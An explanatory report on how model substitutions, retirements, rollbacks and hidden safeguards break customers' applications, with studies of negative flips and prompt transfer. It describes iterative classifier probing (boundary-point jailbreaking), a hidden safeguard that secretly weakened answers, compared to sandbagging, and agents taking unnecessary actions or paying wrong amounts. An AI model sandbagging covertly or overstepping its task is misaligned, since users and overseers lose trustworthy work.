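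A request can fit in the window and still get a poor answer because of its length. Anthropic warns of *context rot*, a decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. The warning is credible because Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own products, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the decline is. In a window of 1,000,000 tokens, the model could therefore fail to follow the lawyer's instruction to ignore the amendment, even if no software had removed that instruction.

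Context rot also means that a smaller window can occasionally improve an application. If the law firm used to send every document in the folder, it would now have to pick out the relevant ones, so the model might overlook fewer clauses. But two models with the same stated window may differ in how well they use it. Before relying on a fallback model, the firm would need to test it on full-length leases with important clauses at the beginning, middle and end.

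## What else breaks when a different model answers, and how often?

A substitute with a large enough context window can still break an application. It may reject the request, answer in a way the customer's software can't use, or lack something the original model built up during earlier work. Some of these failures are easier for the customer to notice and repair than others.

### Requests that the substitute rejects

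Two models from the same developer may accept different settings. According to *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a newsletter post on model retirements, Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.7 return an error if a request changes the default *temperature*, a common setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Suppose the law firm had set a low temperature on an older model to get more consistent results. If it then had to move quickly to Opus 4.8, every request would fail until someone deleted that setting.

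Image settings can also prevent a fallback model from answering. Anthropic lets customers mark an image so that the API returns an error instead of shrinking it, which is useful for a scanned lease with small print. If the customer names a fallback model that would need to shrink the image, the API rejects the whole request at the start. When Anthropic chooses the fallback, it skips any model that would shrink the image, which avoids the error but may leave a flagged request with no fallback.

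The developer can sometimes change a setting that the substitute model doesn't accept. For example, only Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts a thinking setting called "between_tools". When the current version of Anthropic's fallback feature passes a request with this setting from Sonnet 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5, it turns thinking off. The customer gets an answer instead of an error, but from a model that hasn't reasoned first. That answer may be good enough, but the customer is less likely to notice that anything has changed.

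In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined thousands of changes that programmers made to public code when a model they used was retired. About 7.5% of the programmers' notes mentioned changes to settings. In some cases the new model rejected the old limit on answer length, so replacing the model's name wasn't enough to fix the application. These failures are usually easy to find, because every request with that setting fails the same way.

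### Answers that the software can't use

The substitute may accept the request but answer it differently. For example, the law firm's program might expect a bare list of clauses. A lawyer would see nothing wrong if the substitute began its answer with "Here are the clauses you asked for", but the program might stop with an error or file that sentence as the first clause.

Scores are harder to check. Suppose the firm's program asks the model to rate each clause's risk from 1 to 10 and sends any clause rated 7 or higher to a partner. The old model gave one kind of indemnity clause a 7, and the new one gives it a 6. Both ratings are reasonable, but the partner no longer sees those clauses. To fix this, the firm has to compare the two models' ratings on the same leases and choose a new threshold.

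A substitute can also match the original model's accuracy but refuse more often, or write in a tone that doesn't suit the product. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* how the software company Verint replaced the model in a question-answering system with 5.3 million interactions a month. They tested correctness, refusals and style separately. A replacement that mishandled 1% of those interactions would fail 53,000 times a month.

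### Work that doesn't carry over

Some applications rely on things that only the original model can use, such as its own reasoning. The API returns this reasoning in blocks so that the customer's software can send them back with the next message. Only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks, so Anthropic drops them when another model takes over. If Opus 4.8 takes over a long programming task, it can read what Fable 5.1 wrote and did, but not the reasoning behind it. When the Claude Code bug deleted Claude's old reasoning, Claude repeated itself and chose odd tools, and losing the reasoning in a model switch may cause similar problems.

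After a switch in the middle of an answer, the customer's software also has to edit the conversation before sending it back. Anthropic tells customers to delete any reasoning from before the switch and any unfinished calls to their own tools, but to keep the marker showing where the second model took over. If the software sends back reasoning from both sides of the switch without that marker, the API rejects the request. A program that discards any part of a response it doesn't recognise could therefore show the user a good answer and then fail on the next question.

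Changing models is riskier when an action is half finished. For example, a travel agent's program may have booked an outbound flight when the model changes halfway through an instruction to book the return. The new model has to work out from the conversation that only the outbound flight is booked. If the record of that booking is unclear, the new model might book the flight again.

Fine-tuned versions don't carry over either, because the customer trained them from a particular model. Kim found that applications with fine-tuned models needed the most work after a retirement, with a median of 693 added lines of code, compared with six for applications that only sent prompts. The 693 figure is based on 62 applications. Two people checked some cases by hand and got lower numbers for the more complicated applications, but still hundreds of lines. The customer would also have to pay for new training,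 which the line counts don't include.

The same problem affects personalised products that represent each user's preferences as a *soft prompt*, a set of numbers that the system learns and feeds to the model alongside the user's words. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues point out that these numbers become obsolete when the company upgrades the underlying model. They propose an adapter that converts the old soft prompts for the new model, which avoids retraining each one from scratch. In an emergency, though, the company would need an adapter ready for the replacement model.

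### Counting negative flips

To find out how much a substitution breaks, a customer can run the same cases through both models and count the negative flips. Suppose the law firm has 1,000 test cases, of which the old model solves 850 and the new one solves 900. The new model fails 40 that the old one solved, and solves 90 that the old one failed.

The *negative flip rate* is the share of previously correct cases that the new model gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define it as

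negative flip rate = (cases the old model solved and the new one fails) ÷ (cases the old model solved)

For the law firm, this is 40 ÷ 850, so 4.7% of the cases that used to work have stopped working, even though accuracy has risen from 85% to 90%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all cases instead, which would give 4.0%. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

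Small failure rates add up when an application calls the model several times for one job. If the old model got all ten steps of a process right, and each step has an independent 4.7% chance of breaking with the new model, the probability that the process fails is 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰, or about 38%.

More processes would still work overall. A ten-step process had a 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, chance of getting every step right with the old model, and has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance with the new one. Out of 1,000 possible processes, about 75 would break and about 227 would start working. But companies try out processes and keep the ones that work, so the 75 are in daily use, while many of the 227 are ideas they gave up on months ago. A customer can therefore be worse off after an update that improves the model by any ordinary measure.

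Real failures tend to cluster, as classifier flags do, so they would break fewer processes than the formula implies. A later step may also catch an earlier mistake. The 38% is best treated as a warning that a low failure rate per call can mean a high failure rate per job.

### What studies of updates have found

The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, according to Cacioli's account of the study in *Beyond the Mean* (2026).

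The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in a model's behaviour does not show that it has lost a capability, because it may still be able to do the task with a different prompt. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, but a customer whose software sends the same prompt every time still gets the wrong answer. Rewriting the prompt can fix that only if the model still has the ability.

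Programmers normally catch this kind of problem with *regression tests*, which they rerun after every change to check that old features still work. Ma, Yang and Kästner explained why this is difficult with hosted language models. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) summarises their reasons: the model's developer controls the updates, results depend on the exact wording of a prompt, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A customer may therefore not know when to run the tests or whether a failure happened by chance.

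In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured negative flips when one open model replaced another, and found rates above 60% on some tasks. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. They were also common in summarisation, where the score is continuous and even a slightly lower one can count as a flip. A customer might not notice such a small difference, so the highest rates probably overstate the practical damage. According to Cacioli, an adapter that the *MUSCLE* researchers trained to make updates more compatible reduced negative flips by up to 40%.

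Cacioli asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times to separate real changes from luck. Llama 3.1's average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than Llama 3's, but it did reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions. Qwen 3's average was 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but it did reliably worse on 12.7%. These percentages are weaker evidence of real declines than they appear, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many apparent declines as Cacioli found for Qwen, and nearly as many as for Llama.

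Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but improved in law, economics and psychology. Qwen 3 improved in physics, economics and psychology but got worse at law. If the law firm had chosen Qwen 3 for its higher average, it might have got a worse model for its own work.

Xu and Wu provide stronger evidence from more recent commercial models. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the requests. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the chance of a correct answer moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they shuffled the labels 1,000 times, this procedure found almost no false changes.

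| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
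| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every upgrade, the model did reliably worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. The figures are shares of all the questions, so they aren't negative flip rates as Sheng and Lu define them. Xu and Wu also picked tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, because a question that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. An application whose requests are mostly easy for both models should see fewer changes than Xu and Wu found.

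Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions, almost entirely because of formatting. The average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 when Xu and Wu allowed for superficial formatting differences. Someone reading Sol's answers would hardly have noticed the change, but a program that needs an exact format would have failed more often.

Their data also show that running each test only once is unreliable. They picked one answer per question at random from each model, as if a customer had run every test once. This caught 87 of the 202 cases that had got reliably worse, missing more than half. It also raised 88 other alarms, about half of all those a customer would have to investigate, on questions that had improved, hadn't meaningfully changed or were too uncertain to classify.

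Sheng and Lu studied five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tried to predict which correct answers each update would make wrong. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new ones failed between 10 and 17 of those. Every new model therefore failed at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved, though each model had only one attempt per problem.

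No single warning signal worked for every task and update. The new model's confidence was the best signal on multiple-choice questions. On code, comparing the probabilities the two models gave the same answer often worked better. Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they highlight, using the better signal, this prevented 29% to 40% of the negative flips but also lost some answers that only the new model got right. Only one case showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of 164 problems.

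This approach is of little use in a safety emergency. Most of the signals require access to the models' internal numbers, which customers of a hosted model don't have. The developer has that access, but in an emergency the old model is the dangerous one, so sending requests back to it would undo the correction.

### Why prompts don't always transfer

Some of the damage occurs because customers adjust their prompts to suit a particular model, and those prompts may not work as well with any other. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "Model Drifting" in *PromptBridge*. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates did not transfer even between models of the same family.

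The most detailed example comes from Tursio, whose search application turns plain-English questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company had to leave GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI was retiring after a year's notice. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, and OpenAI then announced that it would shut that model down in three months.

Tursio's application passed 100% of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview with the same prompts. The perfect score is partly because Tursio had refined those prompts on GPT-4-32k. The newer models scored lower even though they were better in general. One reason is that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally. When asked how something had changed "over time", it might not sort the results by date unless told to. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find",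 which the software reading its answers couldn't interpret.

A 2% failure rate in tests could affect far more than 2% of users' questions. Tursio makes an average of 33 language model calls per question. If 2% of calls failed independently, about half of all questions would include at least one failed call. The actual share depends on how closely the tests resemble single calls and on how many errors the application can correct.

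Tursio solved the problem by rewriting its prompts. The old prompt for extracting search filters was a few sentences long and came with examples. The new one specified the exact format, including what to return when there were no filters, and told the model to infer columns the user had only implied. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, because GPT-4.1 was already capable of the work. But a customer may not have time to rewrite prompts in an emergency.

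*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found smaller losses when it tested 11 models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Using a prompt optimised for a different model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% compared with the model's ordinary prompt. The effect depended on which model the prompt came from and which one received it, so even if model B's prompt works well on model A, A's prompt may not work well on B. The task has only a few possible answers, which leaves little room for the format errors that caused problems at Tursio.

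*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) looked at prompts that researchers had shortened as far as possible for one model. Prompts shortened for Gemma 2 achieved an average of 96.7% on five other models, and those shortened for Mistral Small achieved 88.8%. Prompts from the other models in the study transferred less reliably. When the researchers used a higher temperature, the Gemma 2 and Mistral Small prompts became shorter and worked less well on other models. A customer who trims a prompt to save money may therefore remove words that a fallback model would need.

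Amazon's *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* helps explain why the losses vary so much. In tests on 128,000 labelled examples, instructions about meaning transferred reliably between models, while instructions about exact formats needed adapting. Xu and Wu's results with strict and lenient scoring are consistent with this. Most capable models will understand the law firm's request for "every clause on liability", but the part of the prompt that makes the answer readable to the firm's program is more likely to fail.

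### Agents that do too much

An agent that changes records can cause more trouble than a model that only writes text. *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, from the AI testing company Toloka, compares GPT-5.5 with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, on 711 simulated office tasks. Each agent had to look up records, apply a company's policies and leave a database in exactly the right state. Toloka ran every task five times.

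Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests but worse on Toloka's tasks. At medium reasoning effort, the success rate on those tasks fell from 65.7% with GPT-5.5 to 62.0% with Sol and 57.0% with Terra. Raising the reasoning effort didn't remove the gap.

Toloka then looked at tasks where the agent went from succeeding in at least four of five attempts to at most one, or the reverse. Across its four comparisons, it found 123 such declines and 30 improvements. In 56% to 60% of the declines, the agent had taken an unnecessary action or entered a wrong value. (Toloka reports two thirds in its summary, but its counts give the lower figure.) In one task, the agent correctly calculated a refund of $662 but paid out $697. Only three or four declines happened because the agent failed to find information.

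This result may not generalise. Toloka designed the benchmark itself, and it tested the two generations in different months, so it can't rule out changes in how OpenAI was running the models. It also reports that all 11 other upgrades it tested, from seven developers, improved the average, so the fall from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 may be unusual. Still, a company relying on public rankings would have expected an improvement, whereas the upgrade produced more duplicate tickets in Toloka's test.

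A new model can also change how well an agent obeys its instructions. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured this for agents under pressure and found significant differences between two of three pairs of models. In the pair with the larger difference, Gemma complied 97.1% of the time and GLM 93.8%, a gap of 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2). An agent moved from Gemma to GLM would break its instructions more than twice as often, in 6.2% of cases instead of 2.9%.

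### When the original model stops answering

Kim's study of retired models comes closest to showing what happens when customers must switch. Kim examined 22,555 code changes on GitHub, where programmers share code, and matched 5,139 of them to retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two people checked a sample of 300, and Kim used their judgements to correct the totals.

An estimated 82% of the switches away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Kim says these applications had already started to fail, which is probably too strong. The two checkers classed only 40% of the post-shutdown switches they examined as repairs to something in use. In another 45%, the programmers described a planned change and mentioned no failure. Some of those applications may have been idle.

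About 8% of the switches involved a silent failure. Typically, the application received an error from the retired model and hid it from the user. One dog-identification program answered "Golden Retriever" whatever the picture showed. Another application's analysis feature had been failing for weeks before anyone noticed. Interface failures should be the easiest kind to detect, but they can look like normal answers if the customer's own software hides the error.

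Customers made far more of their switches before the shutdown when they had longer notice. For three Claude models that Anthropic retired with 60 to 76 days' notice, between 86% and 97% of the switches came after the shutdown, compared with about 14% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. The comparison is imperfect because leaving the Assistants API required customers to rewrite their code, which may have encouraged them to start early. But the pattern held across other retirements, and it suggests that few customers would be ready for a change with no notice.

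Repairs were also slow. Of the switches made after a shutdown, 9% came within a week and 27% within a month. Many GitHub projects are hobbies whose owners may not care about a month's interruption, though popular projects were no quicker to switch before the deadline than unpopular ones. Commercial products with private code may do better, but the study can't show whether they do.

### From planned upgrades to emergencies

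Nearly all these studies concern planned upgrades, where the customer moves to a newer and usually better model. In an emergency, the customer may have to move to an older or weaker one, which can make the damage much worse.

In the law firm's 1,000 cases, switching to the new model broke 40 of the 850 that the old one solved. If the firm then has to go back, it will lose the 90 cases that only the new model solved, out of 900 that were working. That is a negative flip rate of 10%, more than double the rate for the original switch. Under the same assumption of independent steps, a ten-step process that worked before the rollback would then fail about 65% of the time.

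Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.5 did reliably better than GPT-5.4 on 8.2% of the knowledge questions, 17.0% of the mathematics questions and 11.3% of the instruction tests. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI had rolled GPT-5.5 back to GPT-5.4, results on those questions and tests would have got reliably worse. These figures may be too low for real applications, because Xu and Wu used the same prompts throughout, while customers might have adjusted theirs to suit GPT-5.5.

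The damage from targeted substitution is harder to estimate, because the fallback model answers only the flagged requests. These may be unusually difficult, like the hospital's questions about malware, and the fallback model may be weaker at them by design. Comparing the two models on general knowledge or office work is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will answer them. But the original model still answers the customer's other requests, so the total damage may be small even if the fallback model does badly.

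The tests also mostly give each model a whole task from the beginning, but an emergency substitution can happen partway through, after the first model has made decisions that the second has no record of. A fallback model may do worse when it takes over a task than when it starts one, and there is little public evidence on how much worse.

None of the figures in these studies, including 5% and 8%, should therefore be taken as the share of applications that an emergency substitution would break. The studies do make it unlikely that the share would be zero, even if the substitute scores higher on average. They also suggest that customers should first check wherever software has to read the model's answers or act on them.

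### People who depend on a particular model

People can depend on a model without writing any software. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and tried to retire GPT-4o. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI reversed the retirement. According to *Nothing Lasts Forever*, OpenAI then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

An accuracy test would not have predicted this reaction. GPT-5 dealt better with vulnerable users, but a more careful model could seem worse to people who had liked GPT-4o's outgoing personality. The reaction was strong enough to change OpenAI's mind, but we can't tell from its strength how many people felt this way, since a small group can complain loudly.

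The trait that some users missed was closely related to the one that had put others at risk. A developer that replaces a model because it flatters vulnerable people should expect complaints from users who enjoyed the flattery, perhaps including some of the vulnerable people. OpenAI could give in to the complaints and restore GPT-4o in August 2025 because it had been retiring an old product, not responding to an emergency. If it had removed the model to stop an immediate danger, restoring it would have brought the danger back.

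## Should users be told that a model has been changed or replaced?

People who preferred GPT-4o could protest because they knew OpenAI had replaced it. A developer can also change what its customers get without telling them. Anthropic did this with one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, but reversed the decision the day after releasing the model.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

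Anthropic promised in its June 9 launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered a flagged request in place of Fable 5. This applied to requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation*, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

Another safeguard appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips they run on or building the systems that train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage. Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that no other model would take over. Instead, Fable 5 would give a worse answer than it could have.

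The passage listed three ways to do this. Anthropic could change the prompt before it reached the model. It could use a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model. The user would see an ordinary answer under Fable 5's name.

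Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its overall effect would therefore have been small, but it would have affected a few customers heavily. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic each, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to roughly 30% of their requests. AI companies probably send more than average, which would lower the share.

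Researchers objected within hours. On June 10 Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement that flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal.

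Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on June 11, describes the new version. It also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with apparent distress. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched, but the prototypes suggest that a developer that deliberately weakens a model may not get the mild loss of quality it intended.

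### Secrecy and the restriction itself

Telling every affected user would not have answered some critics' objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power over its competitors. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. He worried about people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

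Anthropic kept the restriction. Its system card expresses concern about speeding up developers whose models are as risky as its own but have weaker safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports two further reasons. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, and the company doesn't want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in chips. (The article describes the original safeguard as a switch to a weaker model, which the original system card had ruled out.)

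These are reasons to restrict the model, but not to hide the restriction. The safety motive is also hard to separate from the commercial one, since the rule slows careful competitors as well as reckless ones. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate even if Anthropic's motives were mixed, but called the original version a serious mistake.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, took a similar view of the safeguards. He thought Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, however frustrating, and asked why it had no visible filter for AI research. When Anthropic introduced one, he welcomed it but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

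### Why a developer might hide a correction

Anthropic said in its statement that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target. Anthropic could therefore release Fable 5 sooner, with very few false positives.

A notice helps an attacker by showing which attempts failed. The attacker can write many versions of a blocked request, see which ones the classifier lets through, and base the next round on those. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a method of this kind called boundary-point jailbreaking. UK AISI used it to find prompts that reliably got past Anthropic's classifiers.

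If the developer hides the safeguard, the attacker has to detect it by judging the answers. If code from the full model works 80% of the time and code from the weakened one 60%, the attacker learns very little from a single answer. To have an 80% chance of telling two versions of a prompt apart, at the usual 5% significance level, the attacker would need about 80 answers to each and would have to run the code in every one. Testing 1,000 versions would take about 80,000 requests instead of 1,000.

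Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether this would stop a determined adversary. One thought Chinese developers would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another replied that this might be hard for someone who had never seen the full model do the same work. The reply is convincing if the weakening is subtle. But a developer that has read the system card can use another model for this work. That would achieve Anthropic's aim, though an open refusal would have done so too.

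The post also asks why Anthropic did not hide its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse seems more serious. One possible reason is that a deliberately poor answer can endanger an innocent user. If a classifier wrongly flagged the hospital's request about a suspicious file, the weakened model might miss malware, and the security team would have no reason to check again.

### What users lose without a notice

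Suppose a university team is comparing two ways of training a language model and asks Fable 5 to write the code for both. A classifier flags only the requests about the second method, so the code for that method is worse. The method does badly, and the team abandons it and publishes a false result. A notice would have let the team write the code itself, use another model or leave the comparison out of its paper.

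Hidden safeguards also affect people whose requests are never flagged. The LessWrong post describes conversations with the writer's friends who work on AI safety. Almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, and they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. This is a small group of acquaintances, but their reluctance shows how a safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic could put off many more users than it restricts.

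Users can't report false positives they don't know about, so the developer gets fewer complaints to learn from. The developer could also widen the safeguard without anyone outside knowing. People might notice that the model had got worse at some tasks, but they couldn't tell whether this was a fault or a decision.

On the other hand, Anthropic's visible safeguard is less precise. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One commenter on the LessWrong post was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The answer was so good that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. The false positive did little damage in that case, but the commenter's experience suggests that users can't rely on their own impressions to detect a change.

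Testers need to be told when a model has been replaced so that they know what they have measured. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, which probably explains most of the gap. Without that disclosure, a reader might have concluded that Fable 5 was worse at programming.

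A notice is less useful if it is hard to find. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those that involved a switch to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap does not measure the effect of switching, but without the logs the testers would have had only the combined figure of 22.0%.

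Lambert called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". Some AI safety researchers study whether a model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it could while appearing to help. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have had the same effect on users, although Anthropic, not the model, made the decision. If developers secretly weaken models, outsiders who notice that a model seems to be sandbagging will find it harder to tell whether the cause is a dangerous model or a company policy.

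### General, immediate and delayed notices

Anyone who read the relevant passage in the original system card knew that Fable 5 would weaken some answers, but not which ones. This general notice was enough for a cautious researcher to choose another model, but it was too vague to help the university team find the bad code, and it gave other researchers a reason to doubt good answers. Anthropic also left the safeguard out of the launch post, but including it there would only have made more people aware of the problem.

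A general notice works better when a correction affects everyone. Announcing a rollback doesn't show an attacker which prompts get past a classifier, but it could draw attention to a fault that remains in a snapshot some customers use. The developer can announce the rollback immediately and wait to publish the details until it has corrected the snapshot.

When a correction depends on the request, users need a notice on each affected response. Attackers will see the notice too, but the developer can make probing difficult in other ways. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, so someone who tries 1,000 versions of a blocked prompt leaves a long record. Anthropic also charges for refused requests about building competing models. These measures work less well against an attacker with many accounts, so a notice does reduce security.

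Leaving out the reason for a switch would not reduce that cost by much, because the attacker mainly wants to know whether the classifier reacted. It would also leave honest users unable to tell whether to reword the request, apply for special access or report a mistake.

A *delayed notice* is a possible compromise. Every Monday, for example, the developer could tell each customer which of the previous week's requests had received weakened answers. An attacker who needs the results of one round of requests to plan the next could then complete only one round a week, so a search of 50 rounds would take almost a year. The attacker might need fewer rounds if they sent thousands of versions of a request at once.

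The university team could repeat its experiment after such a notice. But if an agent had put the weakened code into a working product on Tuesday, the customer would have been relying on it for six days. A delayed notice therefore suits research and benchmarks better than work that people act on straight away.

A notice on every affected response is the best default, because it is the only one of the three options that reaches users before they rely on the answer. A short delay in notifying users might be justified while a developer repairs a classifier that attackers are probing. Meanwhile, the developer should pass flagged requests to an ordinary weaker model, as Anthropic now does, rather than deliberately make the original model give bad answers. The user may still get less help than expected.

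### Names that come to point at another model

Developers also replace models under an existing name for reasons unrelated to attackers. On September 10, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash and retired V4 Flash, but kept the old name working by sending requests for it to the new model. From 04:00 UTC on September 14, it planned to send all requests for V4 Pro, its larger model, to V4.1 Flash as well, at the lower Flash price, until it released V4.1 Pro.

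DeepSeek gave customers four days' notice that it was discontinuing V4 Pro. In an email that lionkor (2026) posted in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, the company claimed that V4.1 Flash was better on every key measure and invited customers to report problems they found when comparing the two. The studies of negative flips suggest that some customers' applications would probably have got worse even if V4.1 Flash was better on average.

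The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) collected some of the objections to the switch. One developer had validated a workflow on the old model and did not want to start testing the new one in production. Another, who runs education software, said that each new model follows safety instructions differently, so the company has to review its content for safety again. It has to do this even if the new model is cheaper.

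The V4 Pro redirection may never have happened. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor, reports that DeepSeek changed its plan before the deadline, and quotes DeepSeek's API documentation. The announcement is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek planned the redirection, but not that V4 Pro customers ever received answers from V4.1 Flash.

In May 2025 Google reportedly began sending requests for the March 25 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the May 6 version. This is more misleading than updating an alias, because the date in the model's name made it look like a fixed version. Google announced the change, but a customer who missed the announcement would have received no error.

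Redirection can also increase a customer's bill. Cloudflare, which runs other companies' models, redirected requests for Kimi K2.5 to the more expensive Kimi K2.6 on May 30, 2026, according to its *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI*. Cloudflare had postponed the change by 20 days and advised customers to check the new model's price and abilities first.

In a safety emergency, the developer can take the dangerous model out of service and redirect its name to another model, which can keep applications running. Returning an error instead would be safer for a customer whose software must not use an untested model. The developer has no good reason to hide the change from either kind of customer, since everyone who uses the name gets the same replacement. The developer can email customers and include in every response the name of the model that produced it.

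### How outsiders can detect a substitution

A customer who gets no notice can look for a change in the model's answers, though a single answer is weak evidence. Asking the model its name isn't enough, because it may repeat a name from its system prompt or training.

Comparing many answers works better. Suppose that, when asked to name a fruit, one model says "apple" 60% of the time and another says it 40% of the time. A gap of that size could easily be luck with ten answers from each model, but with 100 from each it would occur by chance only about once in 200 tests.

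In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied this idea to whole pieces of text. The tester collects one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar each pair of answers is. One simple measure counts the positions at which the two texts match. The test calculates

distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

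If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance will be close to zero. To check whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can mix the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If the random splits rarely produce a distance as large as the original, the two sets probably come from different models.

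The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, using an average of ten answers per prompt. When Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some of the 11 companies may have stored the weights less precisely to save money, a common practice called *quantisation*, so the results don't show that they were cheating. The results are also too old to show which services are reliable now.

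*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well tests detect model substitutions that a company tries to hide. Tests that use only the text of the answers had trouble detecting subtle changes, such as quantisation, and substitutions made on only some requests.

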